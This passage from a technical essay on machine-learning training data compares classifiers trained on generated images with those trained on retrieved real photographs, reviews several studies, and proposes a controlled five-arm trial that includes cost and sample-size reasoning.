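Every generator learned from real images, which raises the question of whether to train on those images instead. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had learned from LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned web images. For each task, they made one training set by generating images of the classes and another by searching LAION-2B for images of the same classes, either by class name or with CLIP. From each set, they kept the 30% of images that best matched their labels, and they removed retrieved images that duplicated test images. Then they trained CLIP on each set.

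At equal size, the retrieved images matched or beat the generated ones on all five tasks (ImageNet, textures, aircraft models, car models and flowers). The gap was largest for aircraft. For that task, the researchers measured accuracy after fitting a final layer to the task's own training images. CLIP scored 64.9% without extra data, 68.7% with 139,000 generated images and 82.7% with 139,000 retrieved ones. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy.

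The same logic applies in Huang and colleagues' comparison of edited and ordinary sentence pairs, because a generated image, like an edited sentence, takes the place of a real example. In both experiments the real examples were already available, and the apparent gain over the smaller training set disappeared or looked unimpressive when the comparison included them.

Geng and colleagues, though, generated each image from a caption such as "a close-up of a pink rose in bloom" instead of editing an existing image, so there was no original to contrast it with. They also measured ordinary accuracy and left robustness to later work. Retrieved photographs reflect the web's correlations, so a search for gulls will return many more pictures of the sea than of bamboo forests. The researchers suggest generating combinations that are rare in the generator's training data, and moving a gull to a bamboo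 forest does this.

One of their experiments comes closer to editing. They added noise to the retrieved photographs and let Stable Diffusion redraw them, which kept the content similar but introduced the generator's blurs and distortions. Even the weakest redrawing lowered accuracy on aircraft, while accuracy on ImageNet dropped only once the redrawing was fairly strong. At medium strength, the redrawn photographs were still better training data than fully generated images. An edit that redraws the whole photograph may therefore do harm when classes differ in small details, such as the number of engines, and matter less when classes are very different, such as cats and flutes.

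### Newer generators

Better-looking generated images have not closed the accuracy gap with real photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained ResNet-50 only on generated images and tested it on real ones. Accuracy was 45.5% with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 39.4% with version 3.0, 19.3% with Flux-dev and 9.9% with Qwen's generator, compared with 73.0% when training on ImageNet photographs. The Qwen-trained network scored 97.9% on new images from the same generator, so it had evidently learned its training data well, but the classes in those images were too easy to tell apart.

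Edited images should suffer less from this, because each one keeps an object from a different photograph. The generated parts may still look alike. If the generated forests do, for example, a classifier could learn to recognise them and still rely on real forests.

*SynGallery* (2026) reports the opposite result for a task much closer to label-preserving editing, recognising individual artworks from the Metropolitan Museum. Its generated images show real paintings in artificial gallery rooms, from several angles. The surroundings and viewpoint change but the label stays the same, as when a program pastes a bird onto a new background. With 12,403 training images in each case, replacing all the catalogue photographs with gallery views raised the score from 67.2 to 73.5 on a measure of how reliably the model's confident matches are correct. However, the gallery views probably resemble the test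 photographs more than the catalogue photographs do, so the experiment tests the same shift that the images were designed to cover.

### A design for a fair trial

Five training sets would separate the explanations that these studies leave open. The sizes are only an example.

| Training set | Added to the same 2,000 seed photographs |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | Nothing |
| Equal-size real data | 2,000 new labelled photographs |
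| Equal-cost real data | As many new labelled photographs as the edits' budget buys |
| Unpaired generated images | 2,000 generated images that are not based on the seeds |
| Paired edits | One edited copy of each seed |

The gap between the seeds and the equal-size real data shows how much simply adding data helps. If the paired edits beat the equal-size real data, an edit helps more than a new photograph. If they beat the equal-cost real data, an edit is also worth its price. The real photographs should come from the generator's training data if that is public, or otherwise from a similar collection.

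The size of the equal-cost set depends on how carefully people check the edits. At 28 cents per checked edit, 2,000 edits cost $560. If checking the label of a web photograph costs 11 cents, the same money buys about 5,090 photographs, or about 2.5 per edit. At 2 cents per automatically checked edit, the 2,000 edits cost $40, which buys only about 360 hand-checked photographs. That comparison would unfairly favor the edits, since a model could label the photographs too. Both kinds of image should be checked to the same standard, and the budget should include failed edits.

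The unpaired generated images need the same mix of objects and backgrounds as the edits. Otherwise the edits might perform better only because they weaken the link between gulls and the sea more. In the linear model, the two sets would perform equally well if their noise were the same, because least squares depends only on averages, not on which copy belongs to which original. A real advantage for the edits would have to come from features that the model omits, such as details that only a close comparison reveals, or from a training loss that uses the pairs. If the trial uses such a loss, it should also include a run with randomly matched pairs, as Teney and colleagues did.

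All test images should be unedited, so that recognising the generator's style gives no advantage. One test set should come from the same source as the seeds, and another should contain the shift the edits target, such as birds on unusual backgrounds. The deciding tests should involve shifts that nobody edited for. If the edits change backgrounds, these could be a different camera or season, drawings instead of photographs, or watermarks. The researchers should choose these tests before making any edits and report the worst combination as well as the average, because removing one cue can make an unedited cue cause more errors.

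Each training set needs its own tuning, since a badly tuned baseline may explain some of the early gains on Yelp. Each also needs several samples of seeds and several runs, because Joshi and He's results for word replacement changed when they drew new samples. Test sets should be large, because at 80% accuracy the standard error is 1.8 points with 488 examples (the number of film reviews in the original test) and 0.4 points with 10,000. Researchers should repeat the trial with perhaps 500 and 10,000 seeds, since the edits to sentence pairs beat ordinary data only in small training sets.
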